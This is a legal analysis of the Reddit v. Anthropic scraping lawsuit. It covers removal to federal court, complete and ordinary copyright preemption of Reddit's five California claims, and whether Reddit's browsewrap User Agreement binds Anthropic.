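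## When can a copyright argument move a state-law case into federal court?

A defendant can use a copyright argument to move a state-law case into federal court only by showing that the plaintiff's claim is really a federal one. Showing that copyright law defeats the claim isn't enough, because that is a defence, and a state court can hear it. Anthropic therefore had to persuade Judge Thompson that at least one of Reddit's California claims was really a copyright claim when Reddit filed it.

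### Why a defence is not enough

One ground for bringing a case in federal court is diversity, meaning the two sides are citizens of different states. A company is a citizen of both the state that chartered it and the state where it has its main office, and Reddit and Anthropic share both.

The other ground is a federal question, meaning that the claim arises under federal law, as a copyright claim does. A California court can't hear a copyright claim, but it can decide a copyright question raised as a defence to another kind of claim.

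Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, a judge decides whether a claim arises under federal law by looking at what the plaintiff has to allege, disregarding the defendant's likely answer. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987), in which former employees in California sued the company over promises of job security. Caterpillar argued that its agreement with their union overrode those promises, which raised a question of federal labour law. The Court held that the company could not remove the case to federal court on that basis. It reasoned that the plaintiff "would be master of nothing" if a defendant could choose the court by raising a federal question.

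A defendant can't move a case to federal court on the basis of a federal defence, even if both sides admit that the defence "is the only question truly at issue". Reddit cites *Hunter v. Philip Morris* (2009) for this rule, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California. Under *Hunter*, Anthropic could be right that section 301 of the Copyright Act defeats Reddit's contract claim and still be unable to have a federal judge hear the case.

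*Whyte Monkee Productions LLC et al v. Netflix, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out two exceptions. The first covers a state-law claim that necessarily raises a disputed and substantial federal issue, if a federal court can resolve it without upsetting the balance between federal and state courts. This would not have helped Anthropic much, because Reddit can prove a breach of the User Agreement without proving anything about copyright. Anthropic relied on the second exception, complete preemption.

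### How a state-law claim becomes federal

The Supreme Court explained complete preemption in *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003). Borrowers in Alabama sued a bank in state court, claiming under state law that it had charged them too much interest on loans against their expected tax refunds. The Supreme Court let the bank move the case to federal court. Congress had created a federal claim for excessive interest charged by national banks, with its own remedies and procedures, and the Court concluded that nobody could sue a national bank for excessive interest on any other basis. The borrowers' claim was therefore federal, even though they had brought it under state law.

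The Supreme Court has recognized complete preemption under only three statutes, which cover labour contracts, employee benefit plans and interest charged by national banks. Many more federal statutes support ordinary preemption.

| | Ordinary preemption | Complete preemption |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant argues | Federal law defeats the state-law claim | The claim has been federal from the start |
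| What the judge must decide | Whether federal law displaces the state-law right | Whether Congress made federal law the only basis for a claim of this kind |
| Effect on the choice of court | None | The defendant can remove the case |
| What happens if the argument succeeds | The claim fails | The claim stays in federal court, where the plaintiff must satisfy federal law |

Complete preemption could have defeated one of Reddit's claims as well as keeping the case in federal court. A federal judge who treated the claim as a copyright claim would next have asked whether Reddit could bring it, and it would probably have failed because Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Although Anthropic lost on removal, it can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court, and a judge who accepts that defence will also dismiss the claim.

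### Does the Copyright Act have this effect?

In its motion, Reddit says the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether the Copyright Act can completely preempt a state-law claim. It cites *Amber Coyle, et al. v. Michael O'Rourke, et al.*, a 2015 ruling from the US District Court for the Central District of California that was already ten years old at the time. In that case, two models had agreed to a hair-care photo shoot for $350 each and sued when the company allegedly used the pictures in ways they had not approved. The company removed the case to federal court, arguing that it owned the copyright in the photographs and that the models' claims were really about copying them. The judge sent the case back to state court.

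Reddit's statement still appears to be correct. In July 2026, four months after the Reddit ruling, Google tried the same argument against the radio host David Greene, who says that an artificial voice in its NotebookLM product imitates his. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) returned Greene's case to state court. Judge Charles Breyer explained complete preemption with a Ninth Circuit decision about an oil company and cited no Ninth Circuit decision that applied it to copyright. If the Ninth Circuit had settled whether it applies to copyright by then, he would almost certainly have said so.

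But Reddit quotes only half of the relevant passage. The next sentence of the *Coyle* ruling says that other federal appeals courts have held that the Copyright Act may completely preempt state claims, and it cites four:

- The Fourth Circuit, in *Rosciszewski v. Arete Associates* (1993), a dispute over a computer program.
- The Second Circuit, in *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004), a dispute over the film rights to *The Thin Red Line*. The claim that opened the federal court was for unjust enrichment, which Reddit also pleads.
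- The Sixth Circuit, in *Ritchie v. Williams* (2005), a dispute involving the musician Kid Rock.
- The Fifth Circuit, in *GlobeRanger v. Software AG* (2012), another software case.

Some appeals courts have not ruled on the question. In *Report and Recommendation*, Magistrate Judge David Schultz called it novel within the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states. Still, complete preemption is less unusual in copyright cases than the Supreme Court's list of three statutes suggests.

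The four courts had a reasonable textual argument. Under section 301, rights equivalent to copyright "are governed exclusively by this title", and Congress also barred state courts from hearing copyright claims. It would be odd if a plaintiff could avoid that bar by giving a copyright claim another name.

The argument is harder to apply to a plaintiff like Reddit. The Alabama borrowers lost a state claim for excessive interest but could bring a federal one instead, while Reddit has no copyright claim to fall back on. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), an employee benefits case, the Supreme Court asked whether the plaintiffs could have sued under the federal statute. For nearly all the posts, Reddit could not have sued under the Copyright Act. Anthropic could respond that section 301 would be of little use if it stopped copyright owners from using state law but left everyone else free to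 use it. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and the Ninth Circuit may eventually have to choose between them.

### Why trial courts use the section 301 test

Without a ruling from the Ninth Circuit, federal trial judges in California have borrowed the two-part test for ordinary preemption under section 301. The judge first asks whether the material is a kind that copyright covers, and then whether the state-law right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. The *Coyle* ruling acknowledges that ordinary and complete preemption are different doctrines and says that judges use the test "for guidance".

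Courts have ruled both ways on complete preemption. As the US District Court for the Central District of California recounts, judges found it in disputes over architectural designs and over ideas allegedly taken from a screenplay and a television script. One of the claims in the screenplay case was for breach of an implied contract. Other judges did not find it in a model's claims over photographs, a dispute over jewellery designs, or the toymaker Mattel's claim against a former employee. Mattel's complaint did not make clear whether the employee had allegedly taken ideas and designs or only physical property.

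Borrowing the ordinary preemption test makes sense when it shows that section 301 does not displace a claim, because the section then can't displace the claim so thoroughly that it becomes federal. A judge can send the case back to state court without deciding whether the Copyright Act ever has that effect. In Greene's case, Judge Breyer reasoned that complete preemption could apply only if the claims met the ordinary test, and he found that they didn't. Judge Thompson also didn't need to go further after finding that none of Reddit's claims asserted a right equivalent to copyright.

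Suppose that Reddit's User Agreement said only "do not copy these posts", and that a judge found a claim for breaking it equivalent to copyright. Anthropic would then have a good defence under section 301, but to justify removal it should also have to show that Congress meant to turn such a claim into a federal one, as the bank did in *Beneficial*. If judges stopped at the section 301 test, every successful copyright preemption defence would also be a ground for removal, and the rule in *Caterpillar* would mean very little in copyright disputes.

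Treating complete and ordinary preemption as one question also makes a ruling about which court should hear a case look like a ruling on the defence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) tells clients that the Reddit decision "signals that preemption arguments may not shield AI companies" from state-law claims. That is a fair reading of the judge's reasoning, which also answers the question of ordinary preemption. But she was deciding where the case belonged, and she could have sent it back on the narrower ground that the Copyright Act does not completely preempt claims of this kind, leaving section 301 to the state court.

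As a result, Reddit and Anthropic are arguing about the same test a second time. In June 2026, Anthropic asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the case, again saying that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026).

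### What Anthropic claimed and how Reddit answered

Anthropic left trespass to chattels out of its notice of removal and, according to Bloomberg Government, included only "parts of" the unfair competition claim. Omitting trespass was sensible because that claim concerns the use of someone else's servers, which makes it the hardest of the five to describe as a claim about copying.

Anthropic left the trespass claim out of its removal notice, and Reddit's motion treats this as a concession that the claim is not preempted at all. Reddit then uses that concession to argue against removal of its unfair competition claim. California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff sue over business conduct that is unlawful under some other rule. Reddit relies partly on the alleged trespass to show unlawful conduct, so if the trespass claim is not preempted, that part of the unfair competition claim should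 not be either. The argument works for that part but doesn't protect the others from preemption. Anthropic could also reply that it left the trespass claim out only because it did not need that claim to get into federal court.

Reddit mainly argued that each of its claims requires something that copyright infringement does not, such as a broken promise or a false statement. It did not argue that the Copyright Act can never completely preempt a state-law claim, though Ninth Circuit law left it free to do so. Reddit may have thought it safer to rely on the section 301 test because judges in the district already used it and Reddit could cite many contract cases.

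Anthropic's notice of removal also cited *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the social network X in a scraping case. Reddit responded that the cited passage concerned conflict preemption, which displaces state-law claims that would obstruct the purposes of a federal statute. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, conflict preemption is only a defence and can't justify removal. Reddit was right, so the decision did little to help Anthropic keep the case in federal court, though Anthropic can still use it in state court.

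In its opposition, Anthropic argued that complete preemption was less rare than Reddit said. According to Bloomberg Government, the company argued that several courts, including the Northern District of California, had found claims "completely preempted" when the rights involved were not qualitatively different from copyright. The four appeals court decisions support Anthropic on the general point, but they don't settle whether Reddit's claims meet the test, and Anthropic lost on that question.

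### Why doubt favours the state court

The burden of proof on Anthropic and the rule that any doubt sends a case back to state court come from *Gaus v. Miles* (1992), where the Ninth Circuit described a "strong presumption" against removal. The defendant in *Gaus* had merely asserted that enough money was at stake for a federal court to hear the case. In Reddit's case, the parties largely agreed on the relevant facts and the doubt was about the law, but the presumption still applied.

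Courts resolve doubts about removal in favour of remand mainly because a federal court has no power to hear a case that Congress has not assigned to it, even if both sides agree to stay. If the court discovers at any time before final judgment that it lacks jurisdiction, it must send the case back, so wrongly keeping a case could waste years of work. Wrongly remanding one usually harms the defendant less, because the defendant can still raise its federal defence in state court.

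The presumption in favor of sending cases back to state court has drawbacks. State judges see few copyright disputes because copyright claims must go to federal court, so a defendant with a difficult copyright argument may reasonably prefer a federal judge who knows the subject. The presumption also makes it harder for the law to develop, because judges who resolve doubts by sending cases back have little reason to decide whether the Copyright Act completely preempts any state-law claims.

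### What one federal claim would have been worth

Anthropic argued in its opposition that at least one of Reddit's five claims effectively arose under federal law, according to *Anthropic, Reddit Spar Over Keeping AI Case In Federal Court* (Weld, 2025). One such claim could have kept all five in federal court through supplemental jurisdiction, which covers state-law claims that belong to the same dispute as a federal one. Reddit's claims all concern the same alleged scraping.

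A federal judge may decline to use this power, for instance when the state-law claims are the larger part of the case. As a fallback, Reddit asked the court to keep only the claims it found preempted and return the rest to state court. Reddit cited *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023), in which Judge Susan Illston found some state-law claims preempted and gave the plaintiff a chance to plead a copyright claim instead. He chose not to, and she declined to keep his remaining claims. Judge Illston was also due to hear Reddit's motion when Reddit cited her earlier decision.

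Reddit might also have been able to return the case to state court by dropping whichever claim the judge found to be federal. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal court loses supplemental jurisdiction when a plaintiff amends its complaint after removal to delete every federal claim. If Judge Thompson had found that only the unjust enrichment claim was really about copyright, Reddit could have given it up without losing much, because it had pleaded that claim as a fallback to its contract claim. It could then have asked to return to San Francisco Superior Court with the other four.

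## Why did the court find that copyright law does not displace Reddit's five claims?

Judge Thompson found that each of Reddit's five claims depends on something a copyright owner would not have to prove. Her reasoning is most convincing on the servers and the privacy promises to users, and least convincing on unjust enrichment, where she relied mostly on Reddit's allegations and less on what the claim legally requires.

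### The section 301 test

The judge took her test from *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), a Ninth Circuit case about the poker film *Rounders*. Jeff Grosso, a screenwriter, said that Miramax had used ideas from his script to make the film. His copyright claim failed because the film and the script were not similar enough. But he also claimed that Miramax had implicitly promised to pay for his ideas if it used them. The Ninth Circuit let him pursue that claim because he would have to prove a promise to pay, which a copyright owner never has to do.

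Copyright law displaces a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Those are mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, and publicly perform or display a work.

To decide whether a state-law claim is equivalent to a copyright claim, a judge compares what each requires. A copyright owner has to prove that it owns the copyright and that the defendant, without permission, did something that copyright law reserves to the owner. If the state-law claim requires something more, the judge asks whether this extra element makes it "qualitatively different" from a copyright claim.

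Adding an element to a state claim doesn't always make it qualitatively different from a copyright claim. Suppose California made it illegal to knowingly copy a novel. A plaintiff would have to prove knowledge, which copyright infringement doesn't require, but the wrong would still be copying. If California instead made it illegal to break into a house and copy a manuscript there, the break-in would be a separate wrong. Reddit describes its case as the second kind. Anthropic says there is "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government.

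### Why the posts count as copyright material

Anthropic won the first half of the test. Judge Thompson described Reddit as "a repository of natural human language discussions in website format" and wrote that its content "likely satisfies the first prong", as Rijo quotes the order. She relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that copyright can protect commercial websites, and on *Craigslist v. 3Taps*, in which a compilation of other people's adverts was creative enough to qualify.

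Reddit had tried to narrow this part of the test. It hardly discussed the point directly in its motion, but it consistently described the dispute as one about access to a platform and said it claimed no copyright in the data. On that view, the dispute would concern a service, which isn't a work of authorship.

The judge had good reason not to accept so narrow a view. Reddit says that Anthropic took text and trained a model on it, and text is ordinary copyright material. The users own the copyright, but this half of the test concerns the type of material, not who owns it. Nor does every post have to qualify for protection. Courts generally read section 301 as covering material that is too short or too factual to protect, such as a one-word Reddit comment, since otherwise a state could give somebody control over text that Congress deliberately left free.

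Reddit's point about access fits better in the second half of the test, which asks what kind of wrong the plaintiff is complaining about.

### Breach of contract

According to Reddit, its User Agreement forbids visitors from collecting data with automated software except as robots.txt allows, scraping without written consent, exploiting the service or its content commercially without an agreement, or overburdening the site.

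Judge Thompson found that these terms impose duties that copyright does not. Loeb & Loeb quotes her reference to limits on "methods of access" and to terms that protect the service by "prohibiting conduct that impairs its technical infrastructure". Crowell & Moring says she also relied on the ban on scraping for commercial use. (Loeb & Loeb has her calling the duties "quantitatively different" from those under copyright. Crowell & Moring has "qualitatively", which is the word the test uses, so the other is presumably a slip.)

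Reddit had offered her a broader argument, which would protect almost any contract claim. In *Ryan v. Editions Limited West* (2015), the Ninth Circuit wrote that a contract claim "generally possesses the extra element" needed to survive. The reason is that copyright binds everybody, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A novelist can sue a stranger who copies the book for infringement, but not for breach of contract, because the two never made an agreement.

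This difference applies even to a site as large as Reddit. If a developer only downloaded someone else's archive of Reddit posts, the users who wrote them could still have copyright claims against the developer, but Reddit would have no contract claim.

Anthropic's best reply is that the difference shrinks when a website's terms state that every visitor accepts them. Almost anyone who wants a current copy of Reddit has to visit Reddit, so a term that binds every visitor binds almost everyone. In *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, a commentary published days after Reddit sued, McCarthy (2025) called the case a dispute over the use of content "at its core" and thought Anthropic had very strong arguments that copyright displaced the claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Some courts have accepted similar arguments, including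 the court in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, described in Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024).

The judge's narrower reasoning, that particular terms of the User Agreement restrict access, is more useful to Reddit in San Francisco state court than the general rule from *Ryan*. Not all courts agree that a promise alone is enough to save a contract claim. The Sixth Circuit treats the claim as displaced if the defendant promised only not to copy. In *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), a California appeal court also declined to hold that every contract claim survives, and a later judge described the claim there as a "bare substitute for copyright protection". California trial judges have to follow decisions like *Kabehie*, but they don't have to follow Ninth Circuit decisions like *Ryan*, even on a question of federal law.

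### Is scraping just copying?

Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, made this argument at the March 2026 hearing, Bloomberg Law reported. It is stronger than the result suggests, because a program can't collect text without copying it, and reproduction is the first right that copyright law lists for owners.

Reddit can answer that its terms restrict how somebody collects the text. Scraping and copying often happen together, but either can happen alone. A person can copy a thread by hand without scraping it, while a bot that ignores robots.txt and reloads a page only to check whether a post is still there breaks Reddit's rules on automated access, even though it may keep no lasting copy.

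That isn't quite enough, because a rule about the method of copying may still be a rule about copying. Suppose a publisher's terms say "do not photocopy this book". A reader could copy the book out by hand without breaking that rule, yet few people would say the publisher was protecting something other than its control over copies.

A bot that scrapes Reddit uses Reddit's servers, which must answer every request, whereas a reader who photocopies a book doesn't use the publisher's equipment. Reddit would have a reason to limit those requests even if its pages contained only public-domain works, such as Shakespeare's plays. Judge Thompson's references to access and infrastructure are important because they connect the ban on scraping to this interest, which doesn't depend on copyright.

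The reply is stronger for some contract terms than for others. A ban on overloading the site and a rule that bots must obey robots.txt have little to do with copying. The ban on scraping is closer to copyright, particularly if Reddit would have tolerated the same number of visits from a search engine. Judge Thompson did not need to separate the terms, since Anthropic had to show that the claim as a whole belonged in federal court. A judge deciding how much of the contract Reddit may enforce might have to consider them separately.

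### Does a ban on commercial use add anything?

Reddit also says that Anthropic broke the User Agreement by using the posts in a commercial product. Copyright gives an author no general right to control how people use a work. A company can buy a cookbook and use its recipes in a restaurant, and a consultant can read Reddit and charge clients for what she learns. A contract that forbids either of these uses imposes a restriction that copyright does not.

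Courts have accepted this reasoning for software. In *National Car Rental v. Computer Associates* (1993), a software company alleged that a customer allowed to use a program only for the customer's own data had also used it for other companies' data. The Eighth Circuit held that the limit on use was an extra element. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), customers had agreed to use Altera's design software only to program Altera's chips. Clear Logic got those customers to send it a file the software produced, and used the file to make competing chips. The Ninth Circuit let Altera sue for interference with those contracts because use is "a qualitatively different right" from reproduction.

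Anthropic can respond that training differs from running a program. A customer who already has a program on its computer can run it for a forbidden purpose without acquiring another copy, but a developer has to copy posts into a dataset before it can train a model on them. The commercial use Reddit complains about therefore includes copying. Calling that use "commercial" also doesn't make the complaint a new kind of claim. Copyright owners often sue over commercial copying, and courts consider whether a use is commercial when they decide whether it is fair.

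The software cases still help Reddit, because training involves more than copying, and selling access to the trained model is a further step. But those cases aren't a close match. If the User Agreement banned only commercial use, Anthropic would have a much better argument that Reddit was trying to charge for copies it didn't own. The terms about access make Reddit's contract claim safer, although most of the money is probably in the commercial use.

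### Unjust enrichment

A claim for unjust enrichment can easily become a demand for payment for copied text if that text is the benefit the defendant unjustly kept. Judge Thompson thought Reddit was alleging more than that. According to Crowell & Moring, she relied on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken contractual limits on access, misrepresented its compliance and exploited the platform without authorization.

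In its motion, Reddit compared itself to the plaintiff in *Schrichte v. Tilleman* (2025), a Montana case. He wanted compensation for developing and improving the defendant's software and did not claim to own the data in dispute. The judge let his unjust enrichment claim proceed. Reddit says it likewise wants to be paid for building and maintaining the platform Anthropic used.

Reddit's comparison with Schrichte's case is weaker than Reddit suggests. Schrichte said he had worked on the defendant's own software, so the benefit the defendant received was his labour. Reddit built its platform for its users and advertisers. The benefit Anthropic allegedly took was the posts, and it would have gained the same benefit if someone had given it the posts on a disk.

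Reddit also argues that a claim for unjust enrichment survives if the defendant was enriched by breaking a contract. It cites several trial court decisions, some of which emphasize that the plaintiff pleaded unjust enrichment as an alternative to breach of contract. But Reddit needs that alternative only if its contract claim fails, perhaps because a court finds that Anthropic never agreed to the User Agreement. In that case there was no contract to break, and the unjust enrichment claim would lack the extra element that the contract was meant to supply.

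The remaining allegation would be that Anthropic bypassed safeguards and misstated what it was doing. Those facts could help show that the enrichment was unjust, but an unjust enrichment claim doesn't always require proof of them, and the test is supposed to compare what the claims require. If bad behaviour around the copying were enough, almost any plaintiff could save a copyright-like claim by alleging that the defendant had acted underhandedly.

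A federal court in New York took a stricter view in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because they were mainly about unauthorized reproduction, and getting around a technical barrier did not change that. The defendants had allegedly taken Reddit snippets from Google's search pages, so Reddit had less of an argument about the use of its own servers. Even so, the court rejected much the same extra element that Judge Thompson accepted. I expect this claim to be the easiest of the five for Anthropic to defeat on preemption.

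### Trespass to chattels

The trespass claim is the clearest of the five because Reddit has to prove that Anthropic interfered with its servers, which is not an element of copyright infringement. Someone can infringe copyright in a Reddit post without using the servers, for example by retyping it from a printout. Requesting blank pages can also overload the servers without copying any posts.

Loeb & Loeb reports that Judge Thompson upheld this claim for the same reasons as the unjust enrichment claim, namely the allegations that Anthropic bypassed safeguards. Her conclusion also mentions a simpler reason, that the claim arises from "technical trespass and server impairment".

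Anthropic's best objection is that Reddit hasn't described much interference. McCarthy points out that the complaint refers to diminished server capacity without saying whether the loss was 20% or 0.00002%. If the loss is close to zero, Anthropic could argue that the servers are an excuse and that Reddit's real concern is the posts.

That is a good argument against the claim, but it does not show that section 301 preempts it. The test depends on what Reddit must prove, which includes interference with its property, even if Reddit cannot prove it. That requirement protects the claim from preemption, but it may also be the hardest one for Reddit to meet. A demand for damages would raise a different problem, because the cost of answering a bot's requests follows naturally from a trespass on the servers, but the price of a licence to train on the posts does not.

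### Tortious interference with contract

Reddit's interference claim rests on its promises to users about privacy and deleted posts. According to Crowell & Moring, Judge Thompson accepted that courts sometimes find interference claims preempted when the plaintiff is only trying to recover for copyright infringement under another name. She found Reddit's claim different because it concerns users' privacy, which has little to do with the rights to reproduce and distribute a work.

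She also wrote, according to Rijo's quotation of the order, that Reddit had "met its burden of proof by demonstrating" that Anthropic knowingly disrupted these contracts. This makes sense only as a description of what Reddit alleges, as does her remark that the two companies were "contractually bound".

The obvious extra elements in an interference claim are the contract, the defendant's knowledge of it and the intent to disrupt it. Anthropic can argue that these only describe copying with knowledge and intent, like the imaginary law against knowingly copying a novel. A developer that copies a book could also be said to interfere with the author's publishing contract. If that were enough to avoid preemption, every publisher could turn an infringement claim into a state-law claim.

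Reddit's argument that copyright law does not displace its claims depends on deletion. A user who deletes a post about her depression is harmed if a company still has it, and the harm would be the same if the post were too short for copyright or if a court had ruled that the original copying was fair use. A publisher complaining about lost book sales can't make a similar argument.

Anthropic further replies that deleting a post also lets an author stop distributing it. An author who withdraws a story from WritingPrompts because a magazine has bought it is exercising something very like copyright. But the promise to honour deletions applies whatever the user's reason, and it covers posts in which nobody has a copyright worth enforcing.

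This makes the privacy part of the claim hard to displace. McCarthy, who doubted most of the suit, called interference Reddit's strongest claim and thought copyright would probably not preempt it. The parties argued preemption again in San Francisco in August 2026. Miller (2026) reported that the judge seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule.

Reddit also relies on *Altera*, which is less helpful here than on commercial use. In that case, Clear Logic persuaded Altera's customers to break their promises to Altera. Reddit doesn't accuse Anthropic of persuading Reddit's users to do anything, but alleges that Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its own promises. Whether that is interference under California law is a separate question from preemption.

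### The three branches of unfair competition

In its motion, Reddit accepted that a court must examine each theory of unfair competition separately, so the unlawful, unfair and fraudulent branches of its claim could have different outcomes. Judge Thompson found an extra element in every branch, according to Loeb & Loeb, but some of those findings deserve less confidence than others.

The unlawful branch is based on the alleged trespass and interference, so it has the same extra elements as those claims and would fail if both claims failed.

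For the fraudulent branch, the judge pointed to Anthropic's public statement that it honours robots.txt, which Reddit says was false. Fraud requires a misrepresentation, whereas a developer can infringe copyright while openly announcing that it is copying every post on Reddit. Reddit cited *Valente-Kritzer Video v. Pinckney* (1989), in which the Ninth Circuit treated misrepresentation as an extra element. Anthropic would gain little by objecting that its statement was about scraping, which is a form of copying, because a false statement about copying is still false. It could more plausibly dispute what the statement meant and whether it harmed Reddit.

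The unfair branch is the doubtful one. Judge Thompson found that Reddit had alleged an unfair advantage because it alleged that Anthropic misappropriated its content. Many copyright suits are about taking someone else's text and competing with it, and calling the advantage "unfair" does not add a fact that Reddit has to prove. Reddit's best response is *Yu v. ByteDance*, in which Judge Illston held that allegations of scraping in breach of competitors' terms were not equivalent to a copyright claim. But that response depends on the breach of the terms, so it gives the unfair branch no more protection from displacement by copyright law than the contract claim has.

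### One bot visit under three terms

The wording of a website's terms can change the result even when a bot does the same thing. Suppose a bot requests a page from WritingPrompts, receives a short story with 200 comments, and saves the text. The bot's owner trains a chatbot on the text and sells subscriptions. Assume the owner agreed to the site's terms, which contain only one relevant sentence.

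| The term | When the owner breaks it | Contract claim | Unjust enrichment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not reproduce" | When the bot saves the text | Doubtful, and probably displaced under *Kabehie* | Probably displaced, because Reddit wants payment for a copy |
| "Do not access by automated means" | When the bot requests the page | Survives, because the request is a breach even if the bot saves nothing | Doubtful, because the access was wrongful but the benefit came from the copy |
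| "Pay before commercial use" | When the owner uses the text commercially without paying | Probably survives under *Grosso*, because Reddit must prove a promise to pay | Survives only if Reddit can show at least an implied promise to pay |

Under a "do not reproduce" term, the bot breaches the contract only when it saves the story, however often it visits. Apart from the promise itself, Reddit would be complaining about the same act as an author suing for infringement. A federal judge in California might still allow the contract claim by following *Ryan*, but a state judge following *Kabehie* would have good reason not to.

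A bot breaks a ban on automated access as soon as it requests a page, before it has saved a word. If the author of the story had given the bot's owner permission to train on it, there would be no copyright infringement, but the bot would still have broken the ban. But serving one page costs Reddit only a tiny fraction of a cent, and if Reddit also asks for a licence fee, the owner can argue that the fee is for the copy and not the visit.

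A payment term looks the most like a royalty, which is what copyright owners usually want, yet *Grosso* gives it strong protection from displacement because a copyright owner does not have to prove a promise to pay. Reddit can't make much use of this against Anthropic because the User Agreement forbids commercial use without consent, which is different from a promise to pay for that use.

The other three claims depend less on which sentence is in the terms. The trespass claim would pass the test in all three cases because Reddit must always prove interference with its servers, though a site that bans only reproduction has let the bot in and would struggle to call the visit a trespass. The interference claim would survive if the author later deleted the story and the owner's copy interfered with Reddit's promise to him. The unfair competition claim would survive if it rested on either of those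 claims or on a false statement by the owner about what the bot was doing. If Reddit could show only that the owner had saved the story and made money from it, copyright law would probably displace that claim too.

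## Why did the court treat Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement?

Judge Thompson treated Anthropic as bound because Reddit had alleged that it was, and because she could decide which court should hear the case without testing that allegation. Rijo quotes her finding that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". The complaint's basis for this is thin. It says that Reddit put a link to the agreement on its site and that Anthropic's bots visited the site, which usually isn't enough to form a contract under California law. Reddit has since offered more reasons to think that Anthropic knew the terms, some of them much stronger.

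### The clauses and the hearing

Reddit's September 2024 User Agreement addresses "redditors and people of the Internet" and says, "By accessing or using our Services, you agree to be bound by these Terms." Anyone who doesn't agree may not use the site.

Judge Thompson relied on limits in two later sections of the agreement. Section 3 bans commercial exploitation, and section 7 contains the rules on automated access and overburdening the site. Section 7 allows bots to crawl if they follow robots.txt but prohibits scraping without written consent, and it doesn't explain how crawling differs from scraping.

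At the March 2026 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, agreed that Reddit's terms prohibit scraping. He was describing the text without conceding that Anthropic had accepted it, and he also called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain".

By the time of most of the alleged visits, the permission to crawl covered very little. The programmer Willison (2024) noticed that from about 25 June 2024, Reddit's robots.txt file barred all bots from the whole site, although Google's bots seemed to receive a different version. The 100,000 visits Reddit alleges date from July onwards. If Reddit can prove that a contract existed, it may not have to show that any of those visits involved scraping rather than just crawling, because neither was allowed.

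### What the finding is worth

The judge could consider only the complaint and the notice of removal, as Reddit had reminded her in its motion, so she had no evidence from which to find that a contract existed. Elsewhere in the order, in a passage quoted by Crowell & Moring, she wrote more carefully that Anthropic "allegedly misappropriated" Reddit's content.

The judge didn't need to find that Anthropic was bound by the user agreement, because the section 301 test gives the same result whether or not Reddit can prove its contract. Anthropic had little reason to dispute the contract at that stage, since it could do so later.

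The San Francisco court can decide for itself whether the user agreement binds Anthropic. In California, a finding in one case generally settles an issue for the next only if the parties actually litigated it and the first court had to decide it in a final ruling on the merits. Judge Thompson's sentence meets none of those conditions. Congress also bars appeals from most remand orders, including those based on a lack of jurisdiction, so Anthropic had no way to challenge the sentence. Reddit can quote it, and a state judge may find it persuasive, but Reddit will still have to prove the contract.

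Anthropic can challenge the contract theory before any evidence comes in. On a demurrer, a California judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true but doesn't have to accept its legal conclusions. The judge would therefore assume that Anthropic's bots loaded pages containing a link, but could reject the conclusion that Anthropic accepted the User Agreement by doing so. However, the accounts of the August 2026 demurrer hearing by Daily Journal and by Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, describe an argument about copyright preemption, not about whether the companies had a contract.

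### How a website's terms become a contract

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit explained that under California law, a website's terms bind a visitor only if she has notice of them and agrees to them. She has actual notice if she knows about the terms, and constructive notice if a reasonable person in her position would have noticed them. She can agree through conduct, but only if she intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the website's owner may take it as agreement.

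Courts sort online terms by how a visitor supposedly accepts them:

- In a clickwrap, she ticks a box or clicks a button to accept the terms. Courts routinely enforce these.
- In a scrollwrap, she must also scroll through the whole text first. This gives the strongest notice.
- In a sign-in wrap, a line near a button tells her that she accepts the terms by signing up or continuing, with a link to them. Results vary.
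- In a browsewrap, she supposedly accepts just by using the site. Courts consistently refuse to enforce these unless there is something more.

Small details of a sign-in screen can decide whether a user has agreed to a site's terms. In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. Three screens in a row linked to its terms. On one of them, the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the button below it was labelled "Continue". Two of the three judges held that she had never clearly agreed, while the third thought she had agreed three times.

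Two months later, the Ninth Circuit applied the same approach in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) to a site where people pay experts to answer questions. A company that relies on constructive notice must explain on its page which action counts as agreement, and "even strongly implicit advisement isn't enough". One judge wrote separately that this line of cases had gone wrong, but he followed it.

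Opening an account can change the result. In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, the law professor Goldman (2026) describes a later case against ClassPass that the court distinguished from Chabolla's. The customer in the later case, Blackburn, had created an account through Facebook and clicked a button after seeing a link to the terms.

Reddit's complaint instead alleges that Reddit "prominently displayed" a link to its user agreement and that Anthropic accepted the terms on every visit, which is a browsewrap. In comments published with McCarthy's, Goldman said he looked for the link two days after Reddit sued. He had to search the page for the words, and found them at the bottom of the third column, under a list of popular communities. He thought a contract formed this way would "completely blow up" the law on online agreements.

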